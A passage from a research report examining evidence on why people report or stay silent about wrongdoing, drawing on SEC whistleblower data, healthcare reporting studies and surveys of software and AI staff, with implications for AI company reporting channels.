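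The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, 12,000 of them from two people. Dividing the $60 million by the other 15,000 gives about $4,000 per tip. This is only a rough guide to what a potential whistleblower could expect, because awards can come years after the tip, and an employee with documents has a much better chance than a member of the public with a suspicion. But it shows that a programme known for paying millions can still offer a small expected reward.

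The amounts also vary a lot from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports that 47 people were awarded a total of $255 million, over four times the 2025 total. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in that quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. Someone deciding whether to risk a career would struggle to estimate q or R.

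The available figures suggest that most insiders who won SEC whistleblower awards reported internally first, although critics had feared when the programme began that rewards would encourage employees to bypass their employers. In 2021, about 60% of recipients were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those had first raised the problem internally, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning 2021 Results*, a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon. With 108 recipients that year, that is about 65 insiders, of whom roughly 49 or more had tried their employer first.

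The programme's rules may have contributed to this, since using an internal channel can increase an award. The SEC's largest award at the time, $114 million, went to someone who had repeatedly raised concerns internally before contacting the agency and had suffered serious hardship as a result (SEC, 2021).

More recent figures are hard to find. Platt (2023) points out in *Going Dark(er)* that the SEC had published the share who had reported internally every year since 2014, but left it out of its 2022 report without explanation. The 2025 report doesn't include it either.

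Even with an up-to-date figure, we would know little about people who stay silent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 employees who have seen securities fraud, 40 go to the SEC and win awards, and 30 of those had told their employer first. The other 960 never report outside their company. The reporting rate is 64% if 600 of them told a manager who fixed the problem, but only 4% if all 960 said nothing. In both cases, the SEC would publish that 75% of award winners had told their employer first.

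Award data also can't show whether committed people are more likely to report, because the data cover only people who reported, not those who saw misconduct and stayed silent.

### Experiments with rewards

In an experiment by Stikeleather, employees in a workplace task could report misconduct to their employer. Of those offered a reward, 94.7% reported, compared with 41.4% of those who were not (described in Sommerfeldt, 2021, *Who Gets Stitches?*). A review by Wallmeier also found that rewards increase reporting (cited in Beri and Baker, 2026, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*).

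Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on the common worry that payment displaces moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of conscience might stay quiet to avoid seeming to inform for money. In Stikeleather's experiment, only 5.3% of the people who could earn a reward kept quiet, so the reward can have deterred at most about 5% of them, while it raised the overall reporting rate by 53 percentage points.

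Payment may still have changed why people reported. Some who would have acted on principle may have reported for the money instead, and they might not report in a later case that offered no reward. Real whistleblowers often describe moral motives even when money is available. Beri and Baker cite a study of people who had brought False Claims Act cases against drug companies, in which the three main motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. But those people were explaining themselves afterwards, and some stood to receive large sums.

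Rewards probably also make stated commitments less useful for predicting who will report, because with a large enough reward nearly everyone reports, including people who care little about the harm. Suppose stated commitment correlates at 0.30 with a person's underlying readiness to report. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, its correlation with actual reporting would be about 0.24 when 41% of people report but only about 0.14 when 95% do.

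A game with a certain, immediate reward is very different from a lawsuit that lasts ten years. The effect of a reward may also depend on how an employee is already paid. Sommerfeldt cites an experiment by Rose and colleagues in which a large reward made managers more likely to report externally, but only if their existing pay included restricted stock, which they could not sell freely. Platt cites research, including a 2022 study by Berger and Lee, suggesting that the SEC's reward programme has also deterred some kinds of securities fraud.

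### Protecting people who report

Rewards can make retaliation by colleagues worse. Sommerfeldt asked participants to imagine installing a sprinkler system with three co-workers. One co-worker breaks the rules and has to leave after another reports it. Participants were less willing to cooperate with the whistleblower than with a colleague who had seen nothing. They were even less willing if the whistleblower had received $300, because they thought the motive was selfish.

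Keeping the whistleblower's identity secret removed the extra penalty for taking a reward. But participants then treated everyone left in the group as a possible whistleblower and cooperated less with all of them. Like the surveys, this experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation. If real teams behave the same way, an anonymous channel protects the individual but makes team members trust each other somewhat less.

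The most relevant evidence on legal protection comes from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led employees to expose more frauds. Their data ended two years after the Act and included only 27 employee whistleblowers, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. A ban on retaliation may also do little if employees doubt that anyone will enforce it.

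The SEC does enforce some protections. In 2024 it brought 11 cases against companies and people for obstructing whistleblowers, more than in any earlier year. In one, a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid an $18 million penalty over settlement agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the agency. Such penalties protect the reporting channel, which should raise s in the model as well as lower p.

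### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study, published in March 2026, includes industries beyond finance. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where the sources were unclear, Beri and Baker give a range that covers both possibilities.

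| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% had gone outside their organization by their final report, a pattern similar to that among SEC award winners. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they said, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. A channel's record of fixing problems therefore seems as important as its promises of protection.

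As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample consists of people whose reports succeeded and became famous. That fame probably explains why so few sought anonymity. Among the employees in Dyck and colleagues' fraud cases, 37% hid their identity, nearly three times the share in this sample.

Fame could also inflate the retaliation figure, because whistleblowers whose employers thank them and fix the problem rarely make the news. In the earlier survey of US federal employees, 22% of those identified as the source of a report said they had suffered a reprisal, compared with 57–67% here and 82% in the fraud cases. Many of the federal cases involved waste rather than serious crime, which may also explain some of the difference. But the federal survey asked employees in general, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary reports.

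At least 87% of the 30 seem to have had a moral motive, and at least 27% a financial one. Only four had used legal processes that could have paid them, so the 27% is weak evidence of how well rewards work. The 87% would be evidence that moral motives lead people to report only if those motives were less common among people who keep quiet. If 87% of silent observers also cared about right and wrong, an employer couldn't predict whether an employee would speak up from knowing that they cared. Beri and Baker tried to account for colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little information about them to publish.

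### From fraud to AI safety

Some of this should apply directly to AI companies, where employees who report can also lose their jobs and friends, and have to judge whether anyone will act on a report. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymous channels and protection from retaliation for AI staff. They think rewards may need to exceed the SEC's 10–30% because AI staff could lose lucrative careers and work in a small, close-knit industry.

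Financial fraud is usually illegal and leaves documents that an investigator can check, whereas an AI safety concern is often a disputed judgement about what a system might do in future. The SEC pays only when a sanction follows, so a similar programme would offer nothing to an engineer who thought a lawful release was reckless. It might help someone who knew a company had lied to investors about its testing. Beri and Baker note that AI staff may struggle to tell whether they have good grounds to report a system as high-risk before anyone has used it, and suggest an advice service for them.

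Disagreement about the risk also lowers the chance that a report leads to a fix. Suppose Nadia moves to an AI company and comes to believe that a planned release is unsafe. Fixing the problem is still worth $200,000 to her, and her expected loss from reporting is still $45,000, but she thinks there is only a 20% chance that managers will agree and delay the release. Although her values haven't changed since she reported the fraud, she keeps quiet because the expected benefit of reporting is now $40,000, less than the expected loss.

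If she believed the system could kill thousands of people, she might be willing to give up far more to prevent that, say $10 million. Even a 1% chance of success would then be worth $100,000 to her, enough to justify the same risk. In the model, an employee who cares that much and still stays silent must either expect a much larger loss or think a report has almost no chance of working.

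## How professional duty and rank affect speaking up: evidence from healthcare

US doctors have a duty to report colleagues who are unfit to practise. The American Medical Association includes it in its code of ethics, and many states require it by law when the cause is alcohol, drugs or illness. Researchers have asked doctors whether they accept this duty and what they did when they encountered such a colleague, so medicine allows an unusually direct comparison between an ethical commitment and an act. Medicine also shows how rank affects speaking up, because much hospital work involves carrying out a more senior person's instructions.

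### What doctors accept and what they do

Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,662 US physicians in 2003 and 2004. Kaplan (2008), in *Professionalism in Medicine*, reproduces their main result: 96% agreed that physicians should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered one had not done so. This somewhat overstates the gap. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, the 45% includes physicians who said they "usually" or "sometimes" reported such colleagues, as well as those who said they "never" did.

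Campbell and one other member of that team helped run a revised survey in 2009, which DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) describe in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*.

| | 2003–04 survey | 2009 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who answered | 1,662 | 1,891 |
| Accepted the duty to report | 96% agreed | 64% "completely" agreed |
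| Knew of an unfit colleague in the past three years | – | 17% |
| Observers who reported | 55% in every case | 67% in the most recent case |

These figures don't show that doctors' commitment collapsed in five years while their conduct improved. The 64% includes only physicians who chose the most favourable of four answers. The two reporting rates also measure different things. A physician who has met two cases and has a 67% chance of reporting each has only a 45% chance of having reported both (0.67²). If some physicians had met one case and others two, both rates could reflect the same behaviour.

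Both surveys also depend on doctors admitting they had failed in a professional duty. DesRoches and colleagues think the true rate of silence is probably higher than they found.

### Why doctors kept quiet

DesRoches and colleagues asked the 309 physicians who knew of an unfit colleague whether any of seven reasons had stopped them from reporting at some point in the past three years.

| Reason | Share of the 309 |
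|---|---|
| Someone else was dealing with the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would suffer excessive punishment | 9% |
| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

The percentages look small because they include physicians who always reported. Only about 105 of the 309 had not reported their most recent case. If the 58 who thought someone else was dealing with the problem were all in that group, this belief affected more than half of them, while fear of retribution affected about a third. The true shares are probably lower, since some physicians who gave these reasons may have reported their latest case but not an earlier one.

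A physician can fully accept the duty to report a colleague and still say nothing because they think someone else is dealing with the problem. Sometimes they are right. If three physicians know about the same colleague and each independently has a 67% chance of reporting, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But if each relies on the others to report, nobody will. Maya's team could also stay silent after a failed evaluation, each assuming someone else will report it, particularly if everyone knows that she ran the test.

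### When nearly everyone agrees

Of every 100 physicians in the first survey who had met an unfit colleague, 45 failed to report at least once. If the opinions of these 100 matched those of the whole sample, only 4 of them rejected the duty to report. So at least 41 of the 45 who failed to report (91%) believed that physicians should.

In this best case for the survey question, 55 of the 96 physicians who accepted the duty (57%) always reported. The rate for the whole group was 55%, so learning that a physician accepts the duty would raise the estimated chance that they always report by only 2 percentage points. The correlation between accepting the duty and always reporting could be at most 0.23, so acceptance could explain at most 5% of the variance.

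DesRoches and colleagues changed several questions in the 2009 survey because almost everyone had given the same answer before. The new results allowed a useful test of whether accepting the duty to report predicts reporting, since 64% completely accepted the duty and 67% carried it out, so the correlation could in principle be as high as 0.94. But they analysed beliefs and reporting separately, using characteristics such as sex and type of practice to predict each, and did not check whether the physicians who accepted the duty were the ones who reported. The 96% and 45% from the earlier survey are also group totals, so they don't show this either.

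The 2009 results do allow a comparison between groups of physicians. The percentages below adjust for other differences between the groups.

| Group | Completely accepted the duty | Reported the most recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | 70% | 76% |
| University or medical school | 66% | 77% |
| Group practice | 61% | 71% |
| Solo or two-person practice | 58% | 44% |
| Trained in the US | 67% | 73% |
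| Trained abroad | 56% | 45% |
| Women | 68% | 67% |
| Men | 61% | 66% |

Groups that accepted the duty more often also tended to report more, except when women were compared with men. This is weak evidence about individuals. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may fear losing referrals from other doctors. That fear could make this whole group less willing to report and less likely to say they should, even if, within it, doctors who accepted the duty reported no more often than those who didn't.

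### Testing the same people's attitudes and acts

Two European studies compared individuals. *Measuring Professionalism in Medicine and Nursing* (Lombarts, Plochg and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 2,067 physicians and 2,805 nurses at 74 hospitals in seven countries. It combined their answers to 18 statements about professional values into a score from 0 to 16. Respondents also said whether they had known of an unfit colleague or a serious medical error in the past three years and, if so, whether they had reported it to their hospital or another authority.

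Each odds ratio in the table is for a one-point increase in the score. The last two columns give estimated reporting rates for people who score one standard deviation (2 points) below and above the average, assuming that someone with an average score reports at the overall rate.

| | Observers who reported | Odds ratio | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unfit colleague | 45% | 1.12 | 39% | 51% |
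| Nurses, unfit colleague | 57% | 1.11 | 52% | 62% |
| Physicians, serious error | 39% | 1.14 | 33% | 45% |
| Nurses, serious error | 30% | 1.43 | 17% | 47% |

People with stronger professional values were more likely to have reported in all four cases. In the first three, values explain only 1% to 2% of the variance in the tendency to report, about as much as concern for others explained among US federal employees. For nurses reporting errors, values explain about 13% (a correlation of 0.37). It is unclear why this figure is so much larger, but some of the errors were presumably made by doctors, and nurses may need more conviction to report those.

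Only two of the 18 statements were about reporting to an authority, so a narrower score might have predicted reporting better. But people described their values after they had reported or kept quiet, which could have strengthened the link.

Nurses were more likely to accept a duty to report errors than a duty to report unfit colleagues, but less likely to act on it. Among nurses, 74% agreed that they should report all significant errors and 67% that they should report all unfit colleagues. But only 30% of those who knew of a serious error had reported it, compared with 57% of those who knew of an unfit colleague. Physicians showed the same reversal, with smaller differences. An AI company that ranked possible problems by how many staff said they would report them could therefore misjudge which ones staff would be most likely to report.

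Lombarts and colleagues also counted how many of three quality-improvement activities each person had joined, such as reviewing patient records or taking part in a programme to reduce errors. After adjusting for values, each extra activity was associated with 52% higher odds of having reported an unfit colleague among physicians and 58% higher odds among nurses. In three of the four comparisons, a typical difference in activity mattered more than a typical difference in values. People who take part in these activities may be more committed, but they may also know where to send a report.

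The other study, *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians* (Geuijen, de Rond and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 1,685 Dutch physicians. About 95% said they would act if they suspected that a colleague was using alcohol or controlled medicines at work. Of the 487 who had ever suspected this, 49% had spoken to the colleague, 17% had taken it to someone else, such as a manager, and 34% had done nothing. Speaking privately to the colleague may help, but it doesn't alert others who could act, so the reporting rate was probably well below the two-thirds who did something.

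Most of the 168 physicians who had done nothing apparently expected to act next time. Only 56 people in the whole survey said they would take no action or didn't know what they would do, and 19 gave no answer. Even if all 75 had previously stayed silent, the other 93 silent physicians said they would act. Some may have regretted their silence and meant what they said, but people who have kept quiet can give the same survey answer as people who have spoken up.

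In the final statistical analysis, physicians' attitudes to addiction and to drinking at work did not predict who had acted. This isn't surprising, because someone can disapprove of drinking at work without wanting to confront a colleague. Near-universal agreement also made one estimate very imprecise. Because 99% of physicians thought drinking at work unacceptable, the plausible range for the odds ratio ran from 0.13 to 3.09, so those who held this view could have been far less likely to act, far more likely, or no different. For drinking in the eight hours before work, which 77% thought unacceptable, the range was narrower, from 0.89 to 2.44.

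### The telephoned drug order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses at work. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules also forbade giving medication on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of the nurses had met Dr Smith. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient received it.

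Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse, including all 21 students and 10 of the 12 qualified nurses. Several of the investigators had not expected much compliance either, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos.

As in the first student experiment on obedience, the predictions and the behaviour came from different people, so the study can't show whether the nurses who were most confident they would refuse would have done so. It does show that people can fail to object without reaching a moral decision. About half of the 21 nurses who did not refuse had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. If the nurse who refused had also noticed, only about one in twelve of those who saw the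 problem refused.

The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Breaking the rule against telephone orders had become normal, so such an order was no longer a warning sign. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may not be alarmed by a skipped safety check if teams skip it every month.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital practice. A caller telephoned 18 nurses, gave the name of a real physician they knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium. The nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

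| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Unknown doctor | Name of a doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Colleagues to consult | None available | Yes |
| Nurses who did not go along with the order | 1 of 22 (5%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

The two experiments differed in three ways at once, so we can't tell whether the familiar drug, the chance to consult a colleague or the known doctor's name mattered most. Nurses who know a drug can recognise an overdose, and a colleague can confirm their doubts. The doctor's name seems less likely to explain the difference, since refusing someone you work with should be harder than refusing a stranger. Both experiments were small, and attitudes to doctors may have changed in the decade between them.

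In Hofling's study, 94% of the people who only read about the order said they would refuse. That prediction was badly wrong for the nurses who received the order on his wards, but it would have been nearly right for those in Rank and Jacobson's study. The accuracy of a stated intention can depend largely on the situation the person ends up in. Maya is more like Rank and Jacobson's nurses if she understands the evaluation and can ask a colleague to look at the result, while an engineer alone with an unfamiliar test and an impatient manager is in much the same position as Hofling's.

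Feeling responsible may also help people refuse harmful orders. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an order that they thought could harm a patient. Nurses who refused had a stronger sense of personal responsibility, according to JoVE. But nurses who complied had a reason to remember the decision as the doctor's, so their answers may not reflect how responsible they felt at the time.

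### Challenging someone senior

Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams tried to resuscitate a simulated child. An actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect order for a heart drug, and half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor acted more hierarchically and when team members challenged it poorly.

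*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes another simulation, in which respiratory therapy and paramedic students assisted an actor playing a senior doctor. The doctor kept trying and failing to insert a breathing tube, and the situation became dangerous. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) directly challenged him. The researchers did not count questions or suggestions as challenges, because a senior person can easily dismiss them.

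These students had practised speaking up in a similar emergency about two weeks earlier, and they had no career at stake in the simulation. Even so, more than a third did not challenge the doctor. Neither experiment compared a senior doctor with a junior one making the same mistake, so neither can show how much of the silence was due to rank. Some people may have stayed silent because they were unsure what to do.

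Other evidence suggests that rank does matter. Morrow and colleagues combined 11 qualitative studies covering 504 healthcare workers and found that hierarchy discouraged people from speaking up. Geuijen and colleagues cite a study that followed medical students through their training. At the start, 13% said they would consider reporting a senior colleague's mistake, and by the end fewer than 5% did. People may give a much less flattering answer when a question mentions a senior colleague than when it asks about professional duty. A survey at an AI company could therefore ask whether staff would report someone in a named role, such as the head of research, instead of asking about reporting in general.

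A person's own status could also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Among the Dutch physicians, the odds of acting rose by 3% with each extra year of age, or about 80% over 20 years. In the 2009 US survey, by contrast, physicians with under 10 years of practice reported more often than those with 30 or more (79% and 57%), though that difference could be due to chance.

In the US survey, physicians from underrepresented ethnic minorities reported unfit colleagues less often than other physicians did (47% versus 68%), although the groups did not clearly differ in how often they accepted the duty to report. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that these physicians, and those trained abroad, may feel more vulnerable to retribution. Only 27 of the minority physicians had known of an unfit colleague, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The difference is still consistent with the example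 of Paul, the accountant with a visa, who valued stopping a fraud as much as his colleague did but had more to lose.

### Whether commitment and training can be strengthened

Violato and colleagues also used their simulation to test whether making a commitment changes behaviour. Before the simulated emergency, they randomly assigned some students to write about the harm a patient could suffer if they followed incorrect instructions or stayed silent, and about what they would do to prevent it. The others wrote about a neutral subject, such as a favourite holiday. The researchers hoped the first group would come to see themselves as people who speak up, and act accordingly.

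The writing task had no significant effect on who challenged the doctor. With about 30 students in each group, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 30 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Still, it is one of the few experiments that had people write down a commitment and then observed what they did, and it provides no evidence that having staff write out their principles will make them speak up.

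Evidence on longer programmes is not much more encouraging. Violato and colleagues, citing a review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, conclude that attempts to get health workers to speak up have had "inconsistent and variable" results. Training can teach people what to say, but it may not change their manager or their reasons for keeping quiet.

Feeling prepared to deal with a problem also doesn't guarantee that people will report it. In the 2009 US survey, 69% of physicians in solo or two-person practices felt prepared to deal with an impaired colleague, the same share as in hospitals, but the reporting rate was 44% in those practices and 76% in hospitals. A training course that made staff feel more confident could therefore look successful in a survey without producing more reports.

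DesRoches and colleagues recommend that the reporting system protect the confidentiality of people who file reports and tell them privately what happened as a result. This feedback addresses the belief that nothing will happen, which more physicians gave as a reason for silence than gave fear. The researchers also argue for stronger outside regulation, so that patients depend less on doctors reporting one another.

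### What a rise in reports means

England's National Health Service has used two kinds of figures to judge whether changes to its reporting system worked. One is the annual staff survey responses on whether people feel safe raising concerns. The other is the number of cases that staff have taken to "speak-up guardians", whose job is to help them raise concerns. Neither figure is a reporting rate, because neither shows how many people saw a problem.

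Suppose a hospital received 80 reports last year and 120 this year. The invented numbers below show three ways this could have happened.

| | Staff who saw a problem | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| This year, with more problems | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| This year, with more trust | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| This year, with more problems and less trust | 400 | 30% | 120 |

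In the third case, the hospital has become more dangerous and its staff less willing to speak up, yet the number of reports has risen by half. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The total can also change because staff start to report smaller problems or because several people report the same problem.

Surveys that ask staff whether they feel safe raising a concern have limited value, because most of those who say yes may never have tried. Only 17% of the US physicians had known of an unfit colleague in the previous three years, so about five in six would have answered such a question without a recent case in mind. Confidence could also fall because staff saw a colleague suffer for reporting, or rise because nothing happened that anyone needed to report.

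DesRoches and colleagues estimated the reporting rate with two short questions, asking staff anonymously whether they had seen a serious problem and, if so, whether they had reported the most recent one. An AI company could ask the same questions about failed evaluations or security lapses and compare the answers with the number of reports it received. It could also check a random sample of its test records for unreported problems, which would not depend on staff admitting that they had stayed silent.

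## What AI staff say in surveys about raising concerns

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) has the closest equivalent in software to the two questions that DesRoches and colleagues put to doctors. It reports a survey of 217 people with software jobs, most of whom responded in August 2024 and the rest in January 2025. The survey defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society, and 123 people (57%) said their employer's software raised at least some. Only those 123 saw the questions in the table below, which are slightly shortened.

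| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do you feel your opinions on ethical issues have been valued? | Yes | 61% (75 of 123) |
| When you noticed ethical issues, did you have the ability to intervene? | Rarely or never | 25% (30 of 121) |
| Did you give your perspective on ethical issues to higher-level co-workers? | Rarely or never | 19% (23 of 122) |
| How often did sharing it influence the final product? | Rarely or never | 27% (31 of 116) |

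Only the third question is about something people did. The others are about how people see their workplace, and the one about intervening closely resembles perceived behavioural control.

About 81% of these observers had given their view to someone more senior more often than "rarely". Among the US federal employees described earlier, 57% of observers had reported what they saw. Software staff may not be any braver than federal employees, because a remark in a meeting would count towards the 81%, even if the colleague who heard it had no power to act. Many of the issues, which ranged from selling personal data without consent to apps that blind people couldn't use, are also easy to mention. The 81% is therefore not a reporting rate in the sense used in this report.

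People who gave their views more often also said more often that those views changed the product, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Staff may speak up more where others listen, or speaking up more may give them more influence. Some may also remember speaking up more often, and having more influence, than they did.

### Differences between groups

Women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions were valued and to share them with senior colleagues. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued, and Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their input had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues report test statistics for these differences, not percentages. The statistics for the two differences between women and men correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3.

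The paper interprets the pattern as a sign that marginalised groups are more sensitive to ethics and have more power to act on it. That may be right, but sex can't be separated from race or country in this sample, because white men from the Global North made up 29% of it and Black women from the Global South, mostly Africa, made up another 28%. The second round of recruitment also targeted women, people of colour and people in the Global South, so the groups partly differ in when they answered.

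Differences between employers could also explain some of the gap. Women and Black respondents reported more discussion of ethics when they joined their companies, which suggests that they worked at different companies, or were at least introduced to them differently. Among US doctors, the difference between ethnic groups was in the opposite direction, with minority physicians reporting unfit colleagues less often. A company shouldn't use either result to guess which of its employees will speak up.

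### What machine-learning researchers said they would do

The most detailed answers about refusing work and resigning come from a survey conducted in autumn 2019, which is a long time ago in AI. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

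Respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on military uses of AI. Each person saw two of three uses: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and logistics. Those who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it. The table gives the answers for lethal autonomous weapons, which 58% of respondents strongly opposed.

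| What opponents said they would do | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 1% |
| Avoid working on the project | 75% |
| Tell a superior involved in the decision | More than half |
| Sign a petition against it | More than half |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% |
| Speak out in the media or online | About 34% |

Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Those 31% make up 42% of the people who opposed the weapons work, so about 74% of respondents must have opposed it. The last row of the table is based on that estimate.

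The answers roughly follow the order set out at the start of this report, with fewer people choosing the acts that could end a job. But one answer combined resigning with threatening to resign. Someone who only threatens to resign loses much less, particularly if the employer gives in, so the 42% who chose that answer may include many people who never expected to leave.

Opponents of less controversial work were slightly more likely to say they would do nothing (4% of those who opposed surveillance and 8% of those who opposed logistics). Nearly everyone who objected still expected to act on their objection. In Hofling's study, nearly all the nurses who read about a telephoned drug order said they would not give the drug, but 21 of the 22 nurses who received the order went to give it.

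All of these answers are intentions, and nobody checked what the researchers did later. Checking would have been hard, because most of them may never have faced the decision. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so many were probably imagining a choice made by a university rather than by a company that wanted a defence contract. The question did have a recent precedent, since thousands of Google employees had petitioned against a military project the year before.

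In the same survey, 68% said that AI safety should have higher priority, which is much closer to a statement of values. The figure was 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though the definition of AI safety changed in between. Other surveys of researchers have mostly collected forecasts. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems (both figures are from Fortune, 2026). Respondents could give these forecasts without having any view on whether to report a failed test.

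### What engineers said they had done

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns with a software system" at work, and what they did about it. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers described past actions, but these were self-reported.

Military work was the most common worry (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Some engineers proposed a technical fix or argued with managers. Others asked for a different project, refused the work, gave an ultimatum, resigned or turned down a job offer. One planned to collect documents and take them to the FBI, but didn't do so.

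Two of the interviews show how differently a refusal can turn out. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients and told a manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". Management then reconsidered the update. Another engineer found that a tool for assessing flood insurance would wrongly deny cover to some people because it rounded their location, and suggested a way to flag doubtful cases. The client wasn't interested, the manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit.

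Some engineers acted on a concern without raising it. One deliberately did a bad job of building a system to get past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded managers to drop a system that identified people in photographs, in favour of one that checked whether two photographs showed the same person. The argument that persuaded them was that the team was short of staff. A company that counted ethical complaints could easily miss all three cases.

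Money and immigration status limited what people felt able to do. One engineer found it easier to leave after receiving a life insurance payment. A friendly workplace sometimes made objecting harder because people didn't want to upset a boss they liked. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely.

Everyone in Widder and colleagues' study had an ethical concern, but their responses ranged from quiet avoidance to resignation. Having a concern therefore can't by itself explain why some took bigger risks than others. The researchers warn that because participants volunteered, the study can't show how common these concerns and responses are. An engineer who resigned on principle is probably more likely to fill in a survey about ethics than one who dismissed a concern and kept working.

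BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies* gives some idea of how often such situations come up. BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, surveyed its UK members in August 2023 and received 1,304 responses. On values, 90% said an organisation's reputation for using technology ethically mattered when they were considering working with it. Only 19% said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year, and another 12% weren't sure. BCS concludes that about a third face one each year, apparently by counting everyone who was unsure as having faced one.

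BCS also asked members how their employers had helped them raise and deal with an ethical issue. Of those who answered, 41% had received no support, and 13% of that group said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. If only the roughly 250 people who had faced a challenge answered, the 13% is about 13 people. That is enough to show that retaliation happens in ordinary IT jobs, but far too few to estimate how often.

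### Surveys of staff at the leading AI companies

None of these surveys was aimed at the companies that build the most advanced AI. The only published figures on raising concerns among staff at those companies seem to come from a survey by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave them on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2025, while the survey was still open.

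- 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- Nobody was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

These answers concern knowledge and perceived control. They don't show how many staff would report a problem, or how many had.

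Koch didn't say how many people answered. All four results would fit a sample of only 11 people (6 of 11 is 55%, and 10 of 11 is 91%), but they would also fit a sample of several hundred. The finding that nobody had confidence in the government is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. If almost a quarter of all staff had confidence in it, a random sample of 11 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

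Even if the 55% figure is accurate, its effect on reporting is uncertain. In the federal survey, training in how to report had no detectable relation to whether people reported, but those who had received it were more likely to use only internal channels. Staff who don't know about a policy may be just as likely to report, but more likely to go outside the company. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* includes a comment from the AIWI survey that fits this. The employee thought that telling a journalist anonymously might work best for an urgent and serious concern, but would have preferred a more direct channel if one existed.

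Another employee expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A third believed that going to the government would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Koch said that some of the survey comments he read out were rephrased, so their exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. Full results were promised "in the coming months" in the June 2025 policy proposal, but AIWI doesn't appear to have published them.

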